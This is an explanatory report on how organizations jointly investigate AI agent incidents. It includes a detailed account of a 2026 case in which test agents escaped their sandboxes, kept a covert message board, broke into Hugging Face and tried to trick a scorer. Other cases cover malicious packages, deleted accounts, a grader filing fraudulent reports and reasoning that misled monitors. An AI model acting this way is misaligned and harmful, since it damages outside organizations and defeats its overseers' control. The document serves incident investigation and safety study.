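# Joint investigation and reporting of AI incidents across organizations

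## The organizations in an AI incident and the terms used

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, or to access or actions that nobody authorized. Investigating one is fairly simple when a single company built the system, ran it and suffered the damage. It is often harder with AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools and can take many steps towards a task on their own. One company trains the model and another runs the agent, usually with software from other suppliers, and the harm can fall on an organization that has never dealt with any of them. Each organization keeps its own records, and in a joint investigation they combine those records to find out what happened and how to prevent a repeat.

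Suppose a freight company has an AI agent delete duplicate bookings overnight. The agent runs on a model that the freight company rents from an AI company. It reads email and logs in to websites through a connector, which is software that a third firm sells to link agents to other systems. In an old email, the agent finds a password for a warehouse's booking system. It logs in, mistakes 400 live bookings for duplicates and deletes them. By morning, lorries are queuing at the warehouse, which has no record of their bookings.

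The warehouse has its access logs and database history, so it can list every deleted booking and when it was deleted, to the second. Only the warehouse knows whether the bookings were duplicates. To its staff, the event looks like the work of someone with a stolen password, and the logs may not show that an AI did it, or whose AI it was. The freight company has the instruction it wrote, the permissions it granted and, if it kept them, the agent's commands and the replies. It may believe the task went well. The connector's maker knows which version was running and what errors it produced, but not what the agent was being used for. The AI company has the model, its training history and, for a time at least, the text of the model's reasoning before it acted. That text might show whether the model identified the password as someone else's.

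The incident has several possible explanations. The model may tend to treat any password it finds as permission to use it, the freight company may have worded the instruction carelessly, or the connector may have cut off the part of the email about who the password was for. To choose between them, an investigator has to compare the model's reasoning with the instruction, the email as the connector delivered it, and the warehouse's log, but none of the four organizations has all of these.

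### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The usual starting point for definitions is the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an event or series of events an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

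- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

They count financial and reputational harm to organizations as harm to property, so what happened at the warehouse that morning qualifies. Their notes also cover events that arise when AI systems, including agents, interact with one another, and harm that a system causes during development, before its release.

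The same OECD paper defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The term covers near misses and standing conditions, such as a weakness in a system's design or in the setting where it operates. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or happened to cause no harm. The password in the old email was a hazard for as long as it worked. If the warehouse had changed it the week before, the agent's failed login would have been a near miss.

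The OECD's wording turns on harm, which leaves an awkward gap. An agent that enters a stranger's system, reads a few files and leaves may have done nothing on the list, or nothing that anyone can yet prove. Counting unauthorized access or action as an incident in its own right closes the gap, and an affected organization then need not show a loss before anyone will look into the matter. The price is a longer list of incidents, many of them trivial. (Laws that oblige companies to report incidents draw the line in their own places.)

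### The agent, the roles and the records

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from other AI systems because people give agents goals that take many steps to reach, rather than tasks that can often be finished in one exchange. An agent takes these steps mostly through tool calls, which are single actions through software, such as running a command or opening a web page. The model writes a request that names the tool and what it should do, then pauses while other software carries out the request and sends back the result. The model then continues from there.

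Many models write out their reasoning before and between tool calls. This text, called the chain of thought, is valuable evidence, although it does not always match the process that produced the action. A transcript is the full record of one agent run, containing the instructions, the reasoning, the actions and their results.

The developer is the organization that trained the model, and the operator is the one running the agent when the incident occurred. An affected organization is one whose systems, data or people the agent acted on. Suppliers provide the other software. One organization can fill two of these roles. For example, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator when agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026 (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

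*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sorts the evidence into activity logs, documentation of the AI system and access to it, and information about tools. The table divides this evidence among the four roles for the common case where the operator rents a model over the internet.

| Organization | Records it usually holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chain of thought; exact model version and settings; training history and change logs; inputs and outputs for as long as it stores them | What happened inside the affected organization; permissions and accounts the operator set up |
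| Operator | Instructions; permissions and credentials; tool calls and results; the code that connects the model to its tools | The full chain of thought; how the developer trained or changed the model |
| Supplier | Software versions; error logs; known flaws | The agent's task and reasoning |
| Affected organization | Access logs; altered or missing data; the extent of the harm | Which model acted, who ran it and what it was trying to do |

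The records are divided differently if the operator runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. The operator can then record the whole chain of thought, and the developer has no record of the run.

For rented models, the split is sharpest over the chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's technical documentation, no setting gives customers the raw text. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but many models send no readable reasoning by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same policy, with summaries available on request.

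Both companies can send the reasoning in encrypted form, so that the customer's software can pass it back and the model can continue where it left off. An operator may therefore have the reasoning in its own files but be unable to read it. Ezell and colleagues note that both companies also let some approved customers opt out of having their data stored. If an operator has opted out, the encrypted copy might be the only one left, and reading it would require both the operator's file and the developer's key, if the key still exists.

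EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, shows what an outsider can and cannot establish without these records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused the assistant to give up confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Working from public information, Ezell and colleagues could establish that the software around the model had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults probably need different repairs, and telling them apart would require the model's reasoning and the detailed logs.

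Affected organizations start out knowing even less. When Hugging Face published its first public account of the July 2026 intrusion, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model was behind them. Some of the best evidence was held outside the main organizations. Hugging Face's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, relied on logs from a third-party code-running service that the agents had used.

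### Four jobs that people confuse

After an incident comes to light, several kinds of work begin at about the same time, and people often use one name for all of them. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, separates three of them. The Forum is an industry body whose member companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief does not include a fourth kind, safety investigation, so the features listed for it in the last row of the table come from aviation.

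| Job | Timing | Direction | Purpose | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Among all participants | Learning together and preventing harm | Industry, researchers, governments |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Keeping authorities aware and able to oversee safety | Regulators and oversight bodies, which receive the reports |
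| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Depends on the case | Containing the incident and repairing the damage | Internal teams and affected parties |
| Safety investigation | From soon after the event until the causes are clear | Evidence comes in, findings go out | Preventing a recurrence | Independent investigators, with help from those who hold evidence or expertise |

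In the freight example, the warehouse is doing incident response when it restores its bookings and changes its passwords. If a law requires the freight company to notify a regulator, that notice is incident reporting. The AI company might warn other developers that its model uses passwords it was never given, which is information sharing. The companies can do all three without finding out why the agent deleted the bookings.

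The Frontier Model Forum gives practical reasons for keeping the jobs separate. Companies will share less in a forum if what they say there can trigger a legal duty to report. If a reporting deadline is set as though the company already knows the root cause, it will either lead to premature, unreliable reports or put an unrealistic burden on the company. An authority may also receive reports without having the staff to act on them.

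These points seem right regardless of who made them. The Forum's view of how much companies should have to report calls for more caution, because its own members would have to file many of the mandatory reports. It wants narrow, precise triggers for those reports, with most near misses left to voluntary channels. It argues that a flood of trivial reports would bury the serious ones. But voluntary channels reach only those who belong to them. The Forum has so far piloted its own sharing agreement among its members, so a warning sent through it would not reach the warehouse.

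The brief also gives the lead in incident response to the "affected developer". That suits an attack on an AI company, but in the freight example the warehouse would have to respond first, quite possibly before the developer knew about the incident.

### How a safety investigation differs from other inquiries

Aviation has the clearest model of an investigation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) defines a safety investigation as a process for preventing accidents and incidents. Investigators gather and analyse information, draw conclusions about causes or contributing factors and, where appropriate, make safety recommendations. Under the regulation's definition of "causes", identifying a cause does not assign fault or settle anyone's administrative, civil or criminal liability. Similarly, *Nature of investigation*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, describes investigations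 by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, whose purpose is not to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame.

Other inquiries do what these rules leave out. The police investigate whether someone committed a crime, a regulator investigates whether a company broke a rule, and a civil court decides who pays damages. An organization that hands over an embarrassing record in any of these settings may help build the case against itself, so its lawyers will advise caution. A safety investigation needs such records, so it has to offer some assurance about how others may use them.

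European law also keeps the investigators functionally independent of the aviation regulators. Regulators have much of the expertise, but without this separation, an authority that certified a faulty part would be investigating its own decision. The European Union lists staff of the aviation authorities among the persons who may be involved in an accident, along with the crew and those who designed, built or maintained the aircraft.

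Other inquiries can run in parallel with a separate safety investigation, and sometimes they take over. The NTSB does not investigate criminal activity, and if an event proves to be a crime, local police or the FBI take the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. This rule is hard to apply to agent incidents because an agent's break-in can look just like a criminal's to the organization affected. Hugging Face had reported its intrusion to law enforcement before it learned whose agents were responsible. A safety investigation of such an event may well begin after a police inquiry, when police already hold some of the evidence.

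### What makes agent incidents hard to divide up

Ordinary software failures can also involve more than one company, and investigators have long dealt with them. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts from industry and universities, concede that none of the differences they find is strictly unique to agents, but argue that each is much more pronounced in agents.

One difference is the length of the chain of events. A chatbot's bad answer may involve only one input and one output, while an agent's harmful act can follow hundreds of tool calls. The step that led to the harm may have happened early, in another organization's system. In the freight example, the damage is in the warehouse's database, but the email that led to it is in the freight company's archive. Some evidence may also be lost quickly, because text that steered the agent halfway through a run can be gone by the end.

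Many copies of an agent may be running at once, and some may hand work to others. Gaps in their logs or mismatched clocks can make the order of events uncertain. A login may not identify the copy that used it. For example, OpenAI had given many of its research runs one shared credential for a piece of supplier software, so the credential alone was not enough to tie an action to a run. Investigators also need to know whether an agent was acting under a user's account or had its own identity, because that affects whose permissions it was using.

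An agent given the same instruction twice may also act differently the second time, whereas a faulty program will usually fail again when an engineer reruns it with the same input. A fair rerun of an agent needs the same model version, settings and environment, which requires material from both the developer and the operator. Even then, it may not reveal a broken part. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that every component can perform as expected while their interaction causes harm, so each organization can truthfully report that its own component worked.

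Finally, agents act in systems that their operators do not own. The freight company cannot inspect the warehouse's database to see what its agent did there. It has to ask the warehouse, which has good reason to be wary because the agent has just deleted its bookings. The organizations involved may not even agree on what kind of event occurred. Security teams protect a system from malicious outsiders and are used to incidents with an attacker and a victim. Safety teams try to prevent the AI system from harming others. The warehouse will see an attack and look for an intruder to shut out, while the AI company will see a model that misbehaved and look at its training. Each will keep the records that seem important to its own view of the incident and may not preserve the others.

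## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, and Hugging Face shut the intruder out within days, but the two companies did not connect what they had seen until 20 July. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account of what its staff knew and when.

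The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach an internal server that held software packages for the agents to install. The server ran Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog.

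### Early signals at OpenAI

The trouble began in training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, but wrote a file to the server in the process. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. By 13 May, more agents were finding such notes and adding their own, using the server as a message board even though they were supposed to be working separately.

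On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. Other agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to set up small applications on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow.

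The next signal came on 27 June, when a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package server to leave messages for each other and to reach other machines. Even so, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. They had apparently not discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before.

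Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use caused a server outage. Responders who investigated on 5 July found a user account and add-on programs that nobody had authorized, which showed how much access the agents had gained. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI had a rebuilt server running on 6 July, reported the flaw to JFrog the same day and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

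Staff had by then come across the message board at least twice, in late May and on 27 June. But the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or understand its significance, according to the summary OpenAI published with its report. Some of the evidence was therefore split up within OpenAI before any of it was split between companies. The leaders' repairs closed the known route to administrator control, and the rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect.

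### From the break-in to the first disclosure

The rebuilt server contained the agents for less than two days. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July, but an agent reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Later that day, agents found a new way to leave each other messages on the server.

On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. This gave them a base outside OpenAI. The next day, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exposed one Hugging Face server's passwords and keys. By 16:07 UTC they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups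 of servers. They copied private code and some private data.

OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation to any of this, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's security systems did raise alerts, but ranked them too low for anyone to piece them together during the attack, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

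Hugging Face then tried to work out what had happened using commercial AI models, but they refused to process the attacker's commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that the intruder was a system of AI agents, apparently built on software for security research, but not whose agents they were. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

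The agents kept running, and between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own networks. On 19 July they gained full administrator control of a research cluster. Hugging Face knew about the attack but could not switch the agents off, and OpenAI, which could have done so at any time, did not know that they had attacked anyone.

### How the two companies matched their evidence

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, when it asked as a customer whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

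At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. They did not yet have evidence of a connection to Hugging Face. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the next day, described the intruder only as an AI agent framework.

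OpenAI's investigators found that the agents had used a leaked password to get into a user's account at an outside storage service, which the report calls Organization 1, and had been storing files there. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server.

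These matches differ in strength. OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face's intruder had used the same credentials, but two separate intruders could have obtained them from one source. That was less likely given that both investigations had also found the same storage account. The hostname pointed directly to OpenAI. Together, the three matches made coincidence hard to believe, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible.

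Hugging Face's public notice included none of these details, so nobody at OpenAI could have made the connection by reading it. The hostname might have been enough to reveal the connection on 17 July if Hugging Face had already found it and had a reason to mention it to a worried customer. Instead, the companies made the connection through a request to replace passwords, after OpenAI had begun a separate investigation of its own network.

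### The accounts that followed

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) that the company also pledged to support a joint investigation.

The missing date soon mattered, when Reuters reported that OpenAI had taken several days to connect its agents to the attack. OpenAI replied that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. AI executives were pressing for details, and on 24 July OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a technical report, without saying when. OpenAI's August report confirmed the delay and the intrusion dates that Reuters had reported,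 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face published first, with a technical timeline that OpenAI contributed to. It reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. About 44% of them (7,677) took place on 11 July, when the agents broke in. The total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, mostly from logs on the agents' outside base, so it is best read as a minimum.

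Hugging Face then publicly corrected the timeline, and Dubach tracked the edits in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026). The company first clarified that the campaign had lasted about four and a half days, and that the agents had spent about two and a half of those inside its systems. On 30 July it clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test, and that an unknown third party had set up the application the agents used as their base. It also softened its description of the five customer datasets the agents had opened. It had originally referred to solutions to the test, but now wrote that the names and files suggested a connection to the test. Dubach argues that dated corrections like these are a sign of healthy reporting because readers can see what changed and when. That seems right, although summaries based on the first version, such as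 noze's, still use the stronger wording.

OpenAI revised its statement too. On 28 July it said the "pre-release" model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. It added that agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident.

A larger change came on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees spoke at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. They described the message board, the events of May and the takeover of the package server in early July. Neither company's earlier technical document had mentioned a channel between separate runs, according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*. Outsiders had therefore discussed the case for the first two weeks after the attribution without knowing about this channel, one of the case's central facts.

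Two reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's report covered the events from May to its response in July. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research published the other after three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI reading transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched communicated on the main message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

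The second report confirms only part of the first. METR's researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include OpenAI's detection and response. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the alert of 27 June and what its leaders knew on 5 July.

### Where the accounts differ

Some of the disagreements reflect the records each organization had. Hugging Face's timeline starts on 9 July because the recovered logs begin that day. OpenAI dates the relevant events from 8 July, when its agents regained internet access, and METR dates the incident from the test runs that began on 7 July.

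The companies' accounts also differ on when the agents took over their outside base. Hugging Face's timeline, as Dubach and noze summarize it, shows the agents running commands there with full control at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table of events lists the first command at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. This may be because OpenAI gives the time at which its own records first prove the access, which could be hours after the agents gained it. An investigator combining both companies' logs into one timeline would need to resolve this discrepancy, because it affects the conclusion about which agent arrived first and how.

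Other discrepancies appear in accounts based on the Black Hat talk. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked from a video of the talk and listed both the disclosure and the enquiry it prompted OpenAI to make as a customer under 16 July. OpenAI's report dates the enquiry to 17 July. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face to a second takeover of the package server. OpenAI's table dates that takeover to 13 July, two days after the agents had entered Hugging Face, so it cannot have been how they got in.

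Reports of the talk also disagree about which model first reached the internet on 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) identifies it as an internal research model involved in the Hugging Face breach. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI did not start training its "highly persistent" model until 11 June. OpenAI wrote in its summary that it began training several research models in May and June and that one of them later drove the intrusion, which does not resolve the disagreement.

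Sources disagree even on when Hugging Face released its timeline. Dubach and noze give 27 July, while Forlini gives 29 July. By 29 July, OpenAI had issued its own update, and the press was covering both the timeline and the update.

The headline numbers differ mostly because Hugging Face counted actions, while METR counted agents and their messages. The ratio between these counts means little, since many of the messages had nothing to do with Hugging Face and many of the agents' actions left no trace in its logs. The timeline's summary, which Schneier quotes, refers to "the agent" throughout, although METR found hundreds of agents. Hugging Face could see activity coming from the agents' base but could not directly see the separate runs behind it.

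The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July, both companies said the agents had tried to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of them were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

### The intervals

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: OpenAI investigates the scanning alert | 20 July: the companies make the link | 23 |
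| 5 July: OpenAI finds the compromised server | 20 July: the companies make the link | 15 |
| 13 July: Hugging Face cuts off the agents | 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 |
| 13 July: Hugging Face cuts off the agents | 20 July: the companies make the link | 7 |
| 19 July: OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 20 July: the companies make the link | 1 |
| 21 July: OpenAI makes its role public | 26 August: OpenAI publishes its full report | 36 |

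The 23-day figure is useful mainly as a measure of how long OpenAI had a serious warning without grasping what its agents could do. It overstates the delay in connecting the June alert to the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in did not happen until 11 July. For the first 14 of those days, there was still time to prevent it.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have been enough. OpenAI interrupted its evaluations in early July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. A pause would probably have helped only if OpenAI had used it to understand the message board and cut off every route out of the sandboxes. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

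The seven days from containment to the link are a better measure of how long the evidence stayed divided. During that week, Hugging Face was investigating an unknown attacker, and OpenAI's agents went on to take over part of its research network. Most of the week passed before OpenAI began investigating the 19 July alert, after which the link took about a day.

Both companies released findings during the 36 days before the full report, but unevenly. Hugging Face's account of its own failures, including the alerts that nobody connected, was public within about two weeks of containment. The alert of 27 June and the advice to let the evaluation continue are in OpenAI's report of 26 August, 60 days after the alert, but not in Willison's detailed timeline of the Black Hat talk.

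## Finding incidents and ranking their severity

Companies usually learn of agent incidents from a monitoring alert, a complaint from someone outside the company, or a search of their old transcripts. The Hugging Face intrusion was discovered largely through alerts, and it prompted other organizations to search their transcripts. Some of the incidents they found were months old, and the affected organizations had not noticed them.

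### Live alerts

Only an alert is likely to come early enough to stop an agent. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

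The agents were working on an exercise that involved breaking into a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In one run, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. AISI then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

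The response took only an hour, but the activity had started on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI concedes that its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact and that it had no tool for watching the evaluation as it ran. An agent that approached the same people over an ordinary connection might not have set off any alert.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on a run in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the same behaviour reliably, although Anthropic built them after it knew what to look for.

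Someone also has to interpret the alert correctly. OpenAI warns customers on its page *Misalignment monitoring* that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review, and that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work. OpenAI's staff had investigated the alert of 27 June and still let the evaluation continue.

### Reports from outside

Outsiders can find incidents that a company has missed or has chosen not to publish. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

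OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks and confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Six groups of investigators then found more than ten other sites that agents had used in the same way to help each other cheat on a test. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, this did not amount to hacking, although the agents were getting around a restriction on posting to the web.

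A wiki is unusually easy to investigate because it keeps a public history of every change. Most of the systems that agents enter have no such record, and their owners may notice nothing. When Anthropic contacted organizations that its models had broken into, the two it could initially reach had not detected the activity.

### Searches of old transcripts

Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it notified the affected organizations and Irregular, which had built the tests. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

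The search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in six runs. In each incident, Anthropic had told the model to break into a fictional target and said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open.

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data and, in at least one run, deleted a user account.
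- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 outside systems before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One of those systems leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to get into the company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

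This first search missed a fourth incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to decide which transcripts to examine left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found the incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so was broken. The model tried seven more times to give up. Along the way, it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

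Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer reading. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is fairly reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but it is weaker evidence about harm inside Anthropic's own network, which might leave no web address for the software to detect.

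Searches of this size depend on AI models to do the reading, and those models can fail too. OpenAI has disclosed that in October one of the models it uses to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

OpenAI's own count of incidents has risen gradually. In early August, Reuters (2026) reported that the company and outside experts were reviewing logs from earlier in the year, but Reuters could not establish how many incidents they had found. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports and a framework for tracking and disclosing such cases (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*). By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19. Four had been added that week. They dated from June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model spent money from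 a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

Much less is public about Google and Meta. Both gave METR access to internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. METR's list of incidents from that work includes two that companies shared anonymously, so readers cannot tell whether Google or Meta was involved. All the incidents METR took from company publications came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

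### Why the rates cannot be compared

| Search | Scope | Affected runs | Rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 runs | 6 | 4.3 per 100,000 | Break-ins at outside organizations |
| Anthropic, wider search | About 481 million transcripts | 7 | 1.5 per 100 million | Cases about as severe as the known ones, or worse |
| AISI | 122 runs | 10 | 8.2 per 100 | Any unsanctioned action beyond the test's scope |

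AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's July rate, but the ratio doesn't measure how dangerous their agents are relative to each other, because the runs were set up differently. AISI gave its agents internet access in every run. Anthropic meant to give none, and its 141,006 runs are those in which a model could have got online, which may be far more than the number in which one did. When Anthropic widened its search, it found one more affected run, but its rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 because it had added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which this kind of incident was unlikely.

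The tasks also differed. AISI ran one hard exercise repeatedly, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI also counted less serious acts, such as leaving public messages for other agents, which would not have met Anthropic's standard for a break-in. With 122 runs to review rather than 141,006, AISI's staff could check each one much more closely.

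Even within AISI's test, the rate is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. By subtraction, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions (21%), compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). But one agent left instructions and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have led to several others. Anthropic's six runs were not all independent either, because four came from one unlucky choice of company name.

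### Measuring severity

Counting incidents gives a stray message the same weight as a stolen database, so investigators also need to rank incidents by severity. Severity depends mostly on four things: the harm that occurred, the harm that could have occurred, how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and what it did to hide its actions.

Actual harm is the easiest measure of severity to explain to an outsider, but it depends heavily on luck. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the PyPI package belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. If a hospital's programmers had installed it first, the model's conduct would have been the same, but the damage might have been much worse. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews reporting in other safety-critical industries, separates how far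 a risk materialized from the type of incident. This lets a reporting system record a near miss as a serious event that caused no damage.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines two scales for the agent's conduct, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deceptiveness measures the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users or erasing records.

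Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the bottom, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Within each tier, an AI grader then ranks overreach incidents by how hard the same feat would have been for a human, and deception incidents by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover.

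By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases. METR took 18 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies supplied the other two. Twenty-five cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

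That conclusion holds only for the cases on the list. An agent that erased its tracks would be less likely to appear there, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The list is also not a representative sample, because METR found more than 100 solutions in its evaluations that it judged to be cheating and included only the ones it thought most interesting.

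The way severity is measured can change which incident ranks highest. In July, Anthropic rated the impact of the Opus 4.7 attack as the most serious because of the data the model reached. By September it was most worried about Mythos 5, which had gone to great lengths to publish its package and explained away signs that it was on the real internet. Both judgements are reasonable, since the first considers the damage and the second what the model might do next time.

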